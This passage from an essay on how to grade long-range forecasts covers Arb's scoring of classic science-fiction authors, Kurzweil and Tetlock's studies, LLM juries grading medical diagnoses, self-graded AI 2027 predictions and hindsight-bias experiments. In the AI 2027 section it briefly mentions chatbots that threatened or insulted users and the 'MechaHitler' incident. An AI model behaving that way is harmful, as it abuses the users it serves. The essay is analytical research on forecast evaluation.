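Leaving out the ambiguous predictions affects the comparison, however. Asimov's rate would be 35% if all of his were counted as wrong and 56% if all were counted as right. For Heinlein the range is 28% to 39%. The ranges overlap, so a panel that treated the two men's ambiguous predictions differently could rank them either way. Asimov was probably still the better forecaster, because on the predictions that Arb's graders considered difficult, he got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

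Some grades depend on how generously the judge reads the prediction. In 1964 Clarke wrote that satellites would let a person conduct business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Arb's graders marked this correct. Karnofsky accepted the grade, assuming Clarke meant business calls and not that people would be as productive working from Tahiti. Asimov's 1964 prediction that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have reached Mars, with a manned expedition "in the works", also counts as correct, though a strict judge could question what "in the works" meant in 2014. Karnofsky says he didn't always agree with the grades. Arb offered to pay $5 for every cell of its spreadsheet that a critic persuaded it to change.

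Karnofsky gives no figure for how often Arb's graders agreed with each other. The closest evidence is a small experiment in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, by Jonny Spicer of Sage, a forecasting organisation. Spicer had a language model find and grade the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov, where Arb had found 14. He could match ten of the model's predictions to Arb's, and seven of those got the same grade. With only ten cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions a few times to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, so even the 70% is hard to treat as independent agreement.

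| Forecasts | Number | Horizon | Judges | True or weakly true | Undecided or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil for 2009 | 172 | 10 years | 9 volunteers, about 3 per statement | 42% | 12% |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | 171 | 10 years | Youtopia volunteers, mostly 1 per statement | 30% | 13% |
| Kurzweil for 2019 | 105 | 20 years | 34 volunteers, about 29 per statement | about 24% | about 10% |
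| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 458 | 30 years or more | Arb and its contractors | 37% | 15% |

The percentages in the last row are shares of all 458 predictions, so they are lower than the hit rates above, which leave out ambiguous predictions. The rows can't be compared as measures of skill, since Kurzweil made bolder claims than most people and nobody knows how hard any of the sets was.

### Muehlhauser's reasons for distrust

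The first problem listed in the Open Philanthropy review is vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and Muehlhauser asks how accurate they must be to count as reliable. Another from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in operation between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

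Vagueness probably affects more of the predictions in the table than the 10% to 15% that judges left undecided, because most judges who meet a vague statement pick a meaning and grade it anyway. Nearly everyone gave a verdict on the statement about students and computers, but the verdicts contradicted each other because people had different ideas of "everywhere" and "rarely an issue", or different students in mind. If a panel voted on it, the record would show the majority's yes or no but not the disagreement.

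Some statements were so unclear that it was hard to tell what they predicted. Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 an issue about employment would be "complicated by the growing component" of work that consists of learning. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* asked what this meant, and suggested that it might concern whether anyone could tell working from shirking. The prediction that people would fully recognise the brain as having many specialised regions drew the most "cannot decide" grades, perhaps because this was common knowledge well before 1999 and judges didn't know how to grade a prediction of something already true.

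Even when a forecast gives a precise number, a judge has to decide how much error to allow. Muehlhauser cites a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 as precise enough to grade. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was right if the judge allows a 5% error but wrong if the judge requires the exact number.

Muehlhauser describes a remedy much like grading by a later panel. The forecaster writes down a vague prediction, adds reasoning and examples of what would satisfy it, and names a judge or panel to decide later. His example is a Metaculus question about whether certain companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" for a new kind of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. Two named people would settle the question, and if they disagreed, a majority of three named physicists would. He cautions that this approach is often too expensive, and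 that the forecaster has to predict the judges' psychology as well as the world, including the chance that a judge will be unwilling or unable to answer.

He also complains that some forecasts are clear but can't be checked, because the data are missing, private or unreliable. His examples come from the study he commissioned, where even population forecasts took guesswork to grade. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers found two sources, which disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from the age of 15. To grade a forecast that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, they had to extrapolate from figures for other years.

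Some of the volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions may not have known the facts. A reader of Armstrong's results suspected that ordinary judges underestimate how advanced and widespread new technology is, while Kurzweil overestimates it. The reader proposed showing the judges Kurzweil's evidence for a statement and seeing how many of them changed their grades. This would be worth doing with any panel, because it would separate disagreements about what happened from disagreements about what the words meant. However, the judges might defer to a confident argument.

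The most serious problem for anyone who wants to score these forecasts is that they lack probabilities, and this affects every grading described so far. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) examined a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener described the next 33 years. Karnofsky reports that Albright's 2002 paper judged about 45% of their forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he read them as claiming 90% to 95% confidence. Karnofsky judged them less harshly. He thinks people often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right, and that presenting them with too much confidence is a separate failing.

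The Brier score depends heavily on the probability assigned to each forecast. If Kahn and Wiener meant 45% for every forecast, their average score would be about 0.25. If they meant 90%, it would be 0.45, and if they meant 95%, 0.50. Judges can't recover the intended probability from the text, however carefully they grade the outcomes. Stored AI forecasts would be much better material than the old books in this respect, because the probability is recorded from the start.

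Muehlhauser raises the problem of selection at the start of his review, though it isn't one of his seven numbered problems. People arguing about whether long-range forecasting works list a few old predictions that look prescient or a few that failed, depending on their side. Armstrong avoided this by grading everything in the relevant chapters, and Karnofsky by choosing three writers before he knew their records. Both still chose famous authors, whose books survive partly because readers found them interesting.

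The hit rate also depends on what counts as a prediction. Spicer's first model found 6 predictions in Asimov's article on one run and 17 on another, with identical settings. A second model varied less, finding between 12 and 17. Human readers, too, have to decide whether a sentence contains one prediction or three. Organisers can avoid this problem by fixing their questions before anyone forecasts, though they can still pick questions that favour one side.

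An easy set of questions can also make a poor forecaster look good. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can build a good record by predicting that the world's population will exceed 5 billion in ten years. He wanted a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time of the forecast or a simple extrapolation of the trend. None of the gradings above had one. Arb's graders tried to compensate by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). But they rated them decades later, when hindsight bias makes successful predictions look easy.

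Readers of Armstrong's results disagreed about how obvious it had been that China would be a powerful economy by 2009. One called the prediction quite obvious, since China was already the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999 and the fastest-growing of the seven. Another replied that people had once been just as sure about Japan, whose growth stalled after 1989, and asked why the first reader wouldn't bet on China's next decade if it was so predictable.

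Karnofsky mentions two other academic studies, which found overall accuracy of 76% and 37%, and says these figures are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how hard the predictions were. He is right, and the same is true of his verdict of "fine" on the three novelists, which rests on his impression of how hard their predictions were.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts with recorded outcomes

Muehlhauser thought the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, came closest to avoiding these problems. Since the 1980s, Tetlock had asked political experts to give probabilities on questions that a record could settle. But when Muehlhauser first wrote, few of the ten-year forecasts had been scored. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

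Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts of nuclear proliferation and border changes. In 1988 and 1997, they had asked forecasters how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders through secession, force or negotiation, counting only changes that at least one other state recognised. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Based on the forecasters' descriptions of their own work, the researchers counted 4 of the first group and 11 of the second as experts on proliferation, and 9 of the second group as experts on borders.

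The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers told them to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. The researchers now think they should have used a finer scale.

The forecasters gave probabilities, so Tetlock and colleagues could score the forecasts and compare them with two simple baselines. One predicts that nothing will change. The other gives every country the true rate of change for the period, which nobody could have known in advance. On nuclear proliferation, the experts' average Brier score over all periods was 0.034 and the non-experts' was 0.057. The experts beat both baselines by wide margins at 10 and 25 years.

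On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Nine of the 40 border questions resolved yes over 25 years, so always predicting no change would have scored 0.225, and always giving the true rate of 22.5% would have scored 0.174. Both groups did better than either baseline, and the forecasters averaged about 0.15. Their lead over the true rate isn't large, but they couldn't have known that rate when they made their forecasts.

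Tetlock and colleagues could also work out where the experts' lead on proliferation came from. They sorted the forecasts by the probability given and split the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(xₖ − oₖ)² + (1/N) Σ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

Here xₖ is one of the eleven possible probabilities, nₖ is the number of forecasts that used it, oₖ is the share of those forecasts whose event happened, and N is the total number of forecasts. The first part measures calibration, and a perfect score is zero. The second part is small when the forecaster separates the cases well, so that nearly all or nearly none of the events given each probability happen. The experts scored 0.002 and 0.032 on the two parts, and the non-experts scored 0.003 and 0.054. Both groups were well calibrated, but the experts were better at telling which countries would get the bomb. The gradings of Kurzweil and the novelists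 could not support a finding like this, because it requires forecasts stated as probabilities.

Forecasts about both borders and nuclear weapons became less accurate further into the future, and the error grew two and a half times as fast for borders. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. The authors suggest that at that range, forecasters' differences are mostly random error, which averaging removes.

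Even with recorded outcomes, the researchers faced some disputes about what had happened. India, for example, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but didn't declare itself a nuclear power until its 1998 tests, and one could say that it had in effect been one for years. Tetlock and colleagues admit that such disputes arise because their questions sometimes failed the clairvoyance test. A question passes this test if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words meant.

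But there were few enough disputed outcomes that the researchers could score the forecasts both ways. Treating India as a declared nuclear power in 1988–93 left the five-year scores unchanged to two decimal places. Reversing the outcome for Ethiopia and Eritrea had almost no effect. Counting the dispute between China and India as a border change raised the 25-year border score from 0.15 to 0.17 for both experts and non-experts. The experts kept their lead on proliferation even when the researchers assumed that Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon.

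With 40 questions, reversing one verdict can move an average Brier score by at most 0.025. If judges had found 10% of the questions undecidable, as they did with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, four verdicts would have been open and the average could have moved by up to 0.1. That is more than four times the experts' lead over the non-experts on proliferation. Changed verdicts would affect both groups' scores, so the lead would usually move by less. Still, loosely worded questions would make it much harder for a later panel to show that a small difference between two AI systems was real.

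The proliferation result rests on very few events, a weakness that recorded outcomes can't fix. The five yes answers over 25 years come from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, with the last two counted in both the 1988 and the 1997 sets. The authors chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters some chance of success. They call their evidence wobbly and say that they posed easy questions in a placid period of history.

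Their forecasts of nuclear war, which they collected only in 1997, show how much a score can depend on one event. The proliferation experts gave an 11% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06 over the 10- and 25-year forecasts. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. The two groups' 50- and 100-year forecasts, which come due in 2047 and 2097, hardly differ (29% against 30%, and 40% against 42%), so the experts' better record so far doesn't help anyone choose between the two.

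## Machine predictions compared with expert verdicts

The old forecasts in the previous section all came from people. Researchers have rarely scored a machine's output against expert judgment rather than a recorded outcome. The clearest example spanning decades concerns American diplomatic cables from the 1970s.

### Diplomatic cables and the official record

In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) asked whether people can tell at the time which events historians will later consider important. They used 1,952,029 cables between the US State Department and its embassies and consulates from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, the historians who compile *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official record of US foreign policy, chose 1,723 of these cables, fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers treated whether a cable was chosen as the historians' verdict on it.

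No diplomat had rated the cables for future importance, so the researchers estimated the diplomats' views from the markings on each cable. These included secrecy classifications and the label "Cherokee", which meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. Two historians who knew the period helped choose 22 markings and give each a weight, and a cable's importance score was the sum of the weights of its markings. The researchers and historians chose the markings and weights decades later, so the score is an imperfect guide to what the diplomats thought.

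The researchers also trained a gradient-boosted decision tree, a standard machine-learning method in 2019 that adds up the results of many small sets of rules. It used the markings, other information about each cable and 500 topics that software had identified from words that tend to occur together. They trained it on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978 and used it to predict their choices for 1979, which were 168 of 321,654 cables.

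| Method | Cables flagged | Flagged and chosen | Flagged but not chosen | Chosen but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' markings | 770 | 17 | 753 | 151 |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 173 | 141 |

Both methods did far better than chance. A random cable from 1979 had about one chance in 1,900 of being in the official record, compared with one in 45 for cables flagged by their markings and one in seven for cables flagged by the model. But the markings missed 90% of the cables that the historians chose, and the model missed 84%.

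Risi and colleagues summarise this with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cables that were chosen with the share of chosen cables that were flagged. The model scored 0.14 out of a possible 1, about four times the score for the markings. Both figures slightly overstate performance, because the researchers set each method's cut-off at the value that gave the best F1 score, which nobody could have known in 1979.

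The Brier score would have been a poor choice here, because someone who gave every cable a 0% chance would have had a better score than the model's flags or the markings without finding any important cables. That person would have made 168 mistakes, compared with 314 for the model's flags and 904 for the markings. The F1 score depended heavily on the mix of cables. The markings scored 0.86 when the researchers tested them on equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, but 0.05 on the full collection for all years. An AI system could likewise look very good at spotting important developments on a list where half the items turned out to be important, and still be almost useless on a realistic list.

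The historians' selection is better evidence of which cables mattered than of which didn't. They presumably had a reason for every cable they included, but they may not have read all 1.95 million, and they didn't need to include every cable about the same negotiation. When the researchers read the model's 173 apparent false alarms, they found that 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct picks. Counting those as correct would raise the F1 score to 0.24. This improvement depends on the researchers' reading, because an automatic comparison of the texts hardly changed the share of flags counted as correct, even with loose standards for a match.

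These historians probably had a low hit rate and a false-alarm rate near zero. If they included a third of the cables that deserved it and none that didn't, a forecaster who gave a cable a 30% chance of being important would get the best expected score by reporting 10%. A forecaster who honestly reported 30% would look overconfident.

The historians' choice of records also doesn't represent the judgment of historians in general. It came from one office with one purpose, and the researchers leave open how much scholars would agree about which records are historic. The historians could probably also see the diplomats' markings on the cables. If they looked first at cables labelled for the president, their choice would make the diplomats seem to have had more foresight than they did.

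The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even an observer who knew everything about the present couldn't say how important an event was, because its importance depends on what happens later. A cable from a review of a policy against hiring gay people supports him well. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights, but it had the second-lowest model score of all the cables that the historians chose. It was unclassified and administrative, and the word "homosexuality" did not rank high in any of the 500 topics. A present-day language model would probably recognise the cable's importance, but it would have learned this from decades of later history, so its answer wouldn't be evidence of foresight.

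The researchers also describe their ideal test, in which a team of experts would rate every event as it happened, using agreed rules, and another team would rate the same events by the same rules decades later. With an AI system in place of the first team, this is close to what a later panel would do. Its main advantage over the cable study is that the later judges would have to consider every item. The organisers of a 2040 panel can get this advantage by asking the experts about each item on a fixed list, instead of letting them pick out what they think mattered.

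### Hospital diagnoses scored by two panels and a jury of models

The cable study couldn't measure how much the experts disagreed. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) measured this for medical diagnoses and tested whether language models could replace some of the experts.

The study used 300 cases from South African public hospitals. A panel of two specialists studied each case file separately before meeting to agree on a diagnosis. The panel then scored one language model's diagnosis against its own. The panels also scored 30 diagnoses by ward doctors. They gave marks from 1 to 5 for the main diagnosis, the differential diagnosis (the other conditions considered when the patient arrived), the clinical reasoning and the patient's safety. They didn't mark the ward doctors' reasoning, because nobody had recorded it.

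A second set of panels rescored 30 of the language models' 330 diagnoses. A jury of three models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) rescored nearly all 330, averaging their three scores. The second panels and the jury received the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer, but not the full case.

The table shows how well each agreed with the first panels. The kappa used here gives partial credit for near misses, so a 4 counts as closer to a 5 than a 1 does. The rank correlation is 1 when two judges put the diagnoses in the same order, even if their marks differ. The adjusted column is explained below.

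| What was scored | Kappa, second panels | Kappa, jury | Kappa, jury after adjustment | Rank correlation, second panels | Rank correlation, jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Patient safety | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

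The experts agreed rather poorly, even though the second panels could see the first panel's answer. The jury ranked the diagnoses more like the first panels than the second panels did, but scored them about 0.9 to 1.3 points lower. Rouillard and colleagues corrected this by fitting a curve that converts the jury's scores to the panels' scale without changing their order, and they tested it on cases left out of the fitting. The curve needed 330 diagnoses with expert scores, so it has the same drawback as the anchor questions described earlier.

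The second panels' figures are uncertain because they rest on only 30 diagnoses. Their kappa of 0.41 for the main diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.66. The researchers therefore also compared the jury and the second panels on those 30 diagnoses alone, by resampling them many times. The jury had the higher kappa for the main diagnosis in only 39% of the samples before adjustment and 49% after it. For clinical reasoning, it did better in 87% of the samples before adjustment and nearly all of them after it. The jury was therefore about as good as another panel at judging whether the main diagnosis was right, and probably better at matching the first panel's view of the reasoning.

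The researchers also looked for severe errors, in which a judge gave a dangerous diagnosis a safety mark at least three points higher than the first panel had. The rate was 4.2% for the jury and 16.7% for the second panels. The second figure is based on at most two errors, so the comparison is weak evidence that the jury is safer. The three models tended to make the same mistakes. On eight diagnoses, at least one model made a severe error, and on five of these at least two did. Averaging their marks still left four severe errors, more than o3 made alone.

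The first panel may have made some of these errors. In one case it gave a low safety mark because it wrongly thought the diagnosis had left out tuberculosis. In another, the panel knew the patient's age and the jury didn't, and the age affected how dangerous the diagnosis was. The study had no recorded outcomes to check the panels against.

The choice of experts also mattered. The researchers deliberately included many cases in which every AI system had scored badly against the ward doctors' diagnosis. The specialists disagreed with the ward doctors in 137 of the 300 cases, so some of the apparent AI errors were probably mistakes by the ward doctors.

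These verdicts came soon after the diagnoses, so the study doesn't test the effects of hindsight or of words changing meaning over decades. It does suggest that a panel in 2040 could first write down what had happened, as the specialists did with their diagnoses, and language models could then compare thousands of stored forecasts with that account. This would be most useful for forecasts written in prose, since a panel's yes or no is enough to score a probability. The models' ranking of eight diagnostic systems closely matched the panels' ranking even before the adjustment, which is encouraging if the main aim is to find the best forecaster. But the models always had the experts' answer, so the study doesn't show that they could work out for themselves whether AI had transformed science.

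### Authors who grade their own forecasts about AI

Recent scorecards of forecasts about AI have had shorter delays between forecast and grading, and less formal judges. People wrote these forecasts and often graded their own.

The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, discussed the difficulty of grading such scenarios on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely. A detailed scenario will therefore get many things wrong even if its general direction is right.

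In February 2026, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. Their main finding was that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

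That figure depends on how the authors averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Without grouping by category, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors prefer their method because they consider computing power less central than what the systems can do. This is reasonable, but it changes the projected dates. At 65%, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before the authors allow for slower growth in computing power. The same arithmetic at 84%, counted from April 2025, gives about May 2027 to mid-2028.

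Even predictions about measured quantities took some judgment to score. One was about the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in one version of the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts (2026) took this to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. They replied that the grade was so low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point. As a made-up example, suppose they had predicted a rise from 1.2 to 1.5, and later decided that the true figures were 1.0 at the start and 1.25 now. The rise would be 0.05 out of a predicted 0.3 (17%)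 if measured from the old starting point, but 0.25 out of 0.3 (83%) if measured from the new one. Nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so the grade compares one set of their own estimates with another.

For predictions without numbers, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the scenario and adds comments such as "seems correct" or "broadly accurate", with no fixed scale. It notes that some of these predictions were already true when the scenario was published. The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots threatened or insulted users, and a footnote limited this to behaviour that users hadn't prompted. The grading mentions the "MechaHitler" incident of 2025, which was partly prompted and partly unprompted, but leaves unclear whether it counts against the prediction. One reader complained that "frequently" was never defined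 in the prediction that companies would update their models frequently. A reader of the cross-posted version added that nobody can grade claims about whether a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably does what its makers intend, until something goes wrong.

The closest thing to an independent repeat is *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the *AI 2027* authors. AI agents gather evidence on 53 predictions and draft updates, and he approves every change of status himself. He rated 14 predictions confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable, so 27 of 53 (51%) were on time or better. The share rises to 61% without the predictions that are not yet testable, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. He also writes that most of the capability predictions are running behind,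 which is hard to reconcile with only four "behind" ratings unless many of the late ones are under "emerging". The grading isn't fully independent, since he uses the *AI 2027* authors' grades as one of his reference points.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who worked on the scenario's timelines, compares passages from the scenario with real events. It gives no score because he couldn't measure how many of a story's details were right. In the scenario, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions in 2027, and he compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A generous judge might accept the match, but a strict one would call these different events.

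Other scorecards have the same weakness. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own forecasts and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. A two-year scorecard (2026) of *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, comes from a single grader who used AI to help write it. He rated three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. He also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which the organisers of a later panel could copy. Readers of *How did Leo do?*, another evaluation of the essay, seem to have argued most about the verdict that the essay was wrong about open-source models falling behind.

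### Language models as graders

*Hurtling through 2026*, a forum post that first appeared on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), gave language models a larger part in grading. In January 2026 its author made ten forecasts about what AI would do by the end of the year, five at about 80% probability and five at about 20%. In August the author graded them early with help from two models, Fable and Sol.

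The models gave different answers on whether an AI agent had organised a child's birthday party for around 20 guests. Fable's answer was that one probably had, without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that one probably hadn't. The author leaned towards Sol's answer but left the verdict unclear. Another forecast gave a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI agents had since resolved more than a dozen open questions. But several people objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper, and the author's final verdict was "beaten in spirit".

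These two unclear cases matter a lot for the score. Suppose the forecasts had closed in August, with the other eight graded as the author saw them. The average Brier score would be a good 0.10 if the party had happened and the paper didn't count. With the opposite verdicts it would be 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an earlier test, directly compared a model's grades with a person's on 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. An outside grader scored them in about an hour on Arb's scale (0 for wrong, 1 for ambiguous, 2 for right). He marked 19 right, 9 ambiguous and 7 wrong, and changed several marks after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*.

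He then gave the predictions for 2022 and 2023 to o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025. Its marks differed from his by an average of 0.75 points on a scale with a range of two points. He had marked 12 of the predictions for those years right, 5 ambiguous and 2 wrong, so marking every prediction as right would have given an average difference of only 0.47. The model did worse than that, at least if he tested it on the same predictions. It had no web access, and he thought that missing information explained many of the disagreements. He hoped that a better system with web search could reduce the gap to about 0.2. In January 2025 or soon after, the model also graded a prediction for 2030 as though the date had already passed.

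Newer models would surely do better, and a person's hour of quick judgments isn't an expert verdict. Still, the test is consistent with the hospital study, where the models did well when given the experts' answer. Results also vary between expert tasks. Rouillard and colleagues cite an assessment of clinical advice in Rwanda in which the best AI judges matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria and did worse on Kinyarwanda text. AI judges may also make the same mistakes as the AI forecasters they grade.

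A model that has to research outcomes itself may also accept advertising as evidence. One forecast in *Hurtling through 2026* was that AI could turn a short prompt into a coherent four-minute video with a plot and at least two characters. Several start-ups seemed to offer this, and Fable at first counted the forecast as achieved. When the author asked both models for the best specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

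## Experiments on judges who know the outcome

The people who graded Kurzweil's predictions knew how things had turned out, and the 2040 panel will too. How much this matters depends on what the organisers ask the panel. They might ask whether the event happened, which is enough to compute an ordinary score. They might ask how likely the event had seemed beforehand, as Gooen's proposal does. Or they might ask how good a forecast was, which is tempting when an AI system has stored a page of reasoning along with its probability.

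A panel has to know what happened to say whether AI transformed science. That knowledge can still mislead the panel, because people tend to read a vague question in whatever way fits events, as Armstrong warned Kurzweil's graders. But a panel that has to estimate what was foreseeable, or how skilful a forecaster was, must set aside its knowledge of the outcome, and people do this badly. Hindsight bias distorts estimates of how likely an event had seemed. Outcome bias distorts ratings of quality, because people rate a decision or forecast by how things turned out instead of by what was known at the time.

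These experiments tested estimates of foreseeability and ratings of quality. The claim that hindsight does less harm when a panel only reports what happened is an inference from what that task requires, because no experiment compared it with the other two.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The classic evidence comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened. Each of these groups was told a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then gave each outcome a probability based on the passage, with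 the four probabilities required to add up to 100%.

These are the average answers from one version of the experiment, with about 20 people in each group:

| What the group read about the outcome | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate with a peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 21% | 32% | 12% |
| The British won | 57% | 14% | 15% | 13% |
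| The Gurkhas won | 30% | 38% | 20% | 11% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 26% | 17% | 48% | 10% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 33% | 16% | 24% | 27% |

The British did win, but each outcome looked more likely to the people who believed it had happened, whether or not it had. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. The reported outcome got a higher probability in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points and a range of 3.6 to 23.4.

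Being told that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average, and the odds of surprising outcomes rose by the largest factor. In a passage about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, people who hadn't heard the ending gave one outcome an 11% chance, while people who thought it had happened gave it 31%, more than triple the odds. This is a problem for long-range questions, because the events people most want to discuss afterwards are often the ones that surprised them.

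Some of the rise might be reasonable because, as Fischhoff concedes, judges could be learning from the outcome. Someone told that the Gurkhas won has learned something about how strong they were. In his second experiment, Fischhoff largely ruled out this defence by asking 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than people who didn't know it. The difference between 9.2 and the original 10.8 could easily be due to chance.

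The third experiment comes closest to what Gooen would ask of a panel. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess the probabilities given by students at other universities who didn't know the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed probabilities for it 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't. So people misjudged other forecasters' foresight by about as much as they misjudged their own.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts people thought important. One sentence in the Gurkha passage was about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. People who were given no outcome rated its relevance 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Those who thought the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Students trying to ignore the outcome showed the same pattern.

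Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chance of various results, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. An AI system's stored forecast doesn't change in this way, but a panel member in 2040 who tries to recall how things looked in 2026 will have the same trouble.

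### What a bias of this size would do to scores

A nine-point shift would do less damage than one might expect when forecasts are scored against a judge's probability. With four possible outcomes, the average foresight probability is 25%, so a rise of 9.2 points takes the judge about an eighth of the way to certainty. If the experts in the earlier comparison between forecasts of 1% and 3% also moved an eighth of the way towards whatever happened, it would take about ten questions instead of four to show the better forecaster's lead, still far fewer than the 400 needed when scoring against outcomes.

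This assumes that judges lower their probabilities after a no as much, proportionally, as they raise them after a yes. Fischhoff's design can't show whether they do. The four probabilities had to sum to 100%, so any rise for one outcome forced an equal total fall among the others. If judges moved only after a yes, their average would be too high.

The calculation also assumes that the laboratory shift carries over to a real panel. Fischhoff's students spent 20 to 30 minutes on stories they had no stake in, and learned the outcome from one sentence. A scientist who has spent fourteen years working alongside AI will know the outcome in far more detail, which probably makes the old uncertainty harder to recover. But the scientist may also remember the arguments of 2026, while no student had such memories of the conflict with the Gurkhas.

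### Replications and meta-analyses

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt and two failed ones. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, this means that about 73% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment from 1977 with 608 people and found d = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

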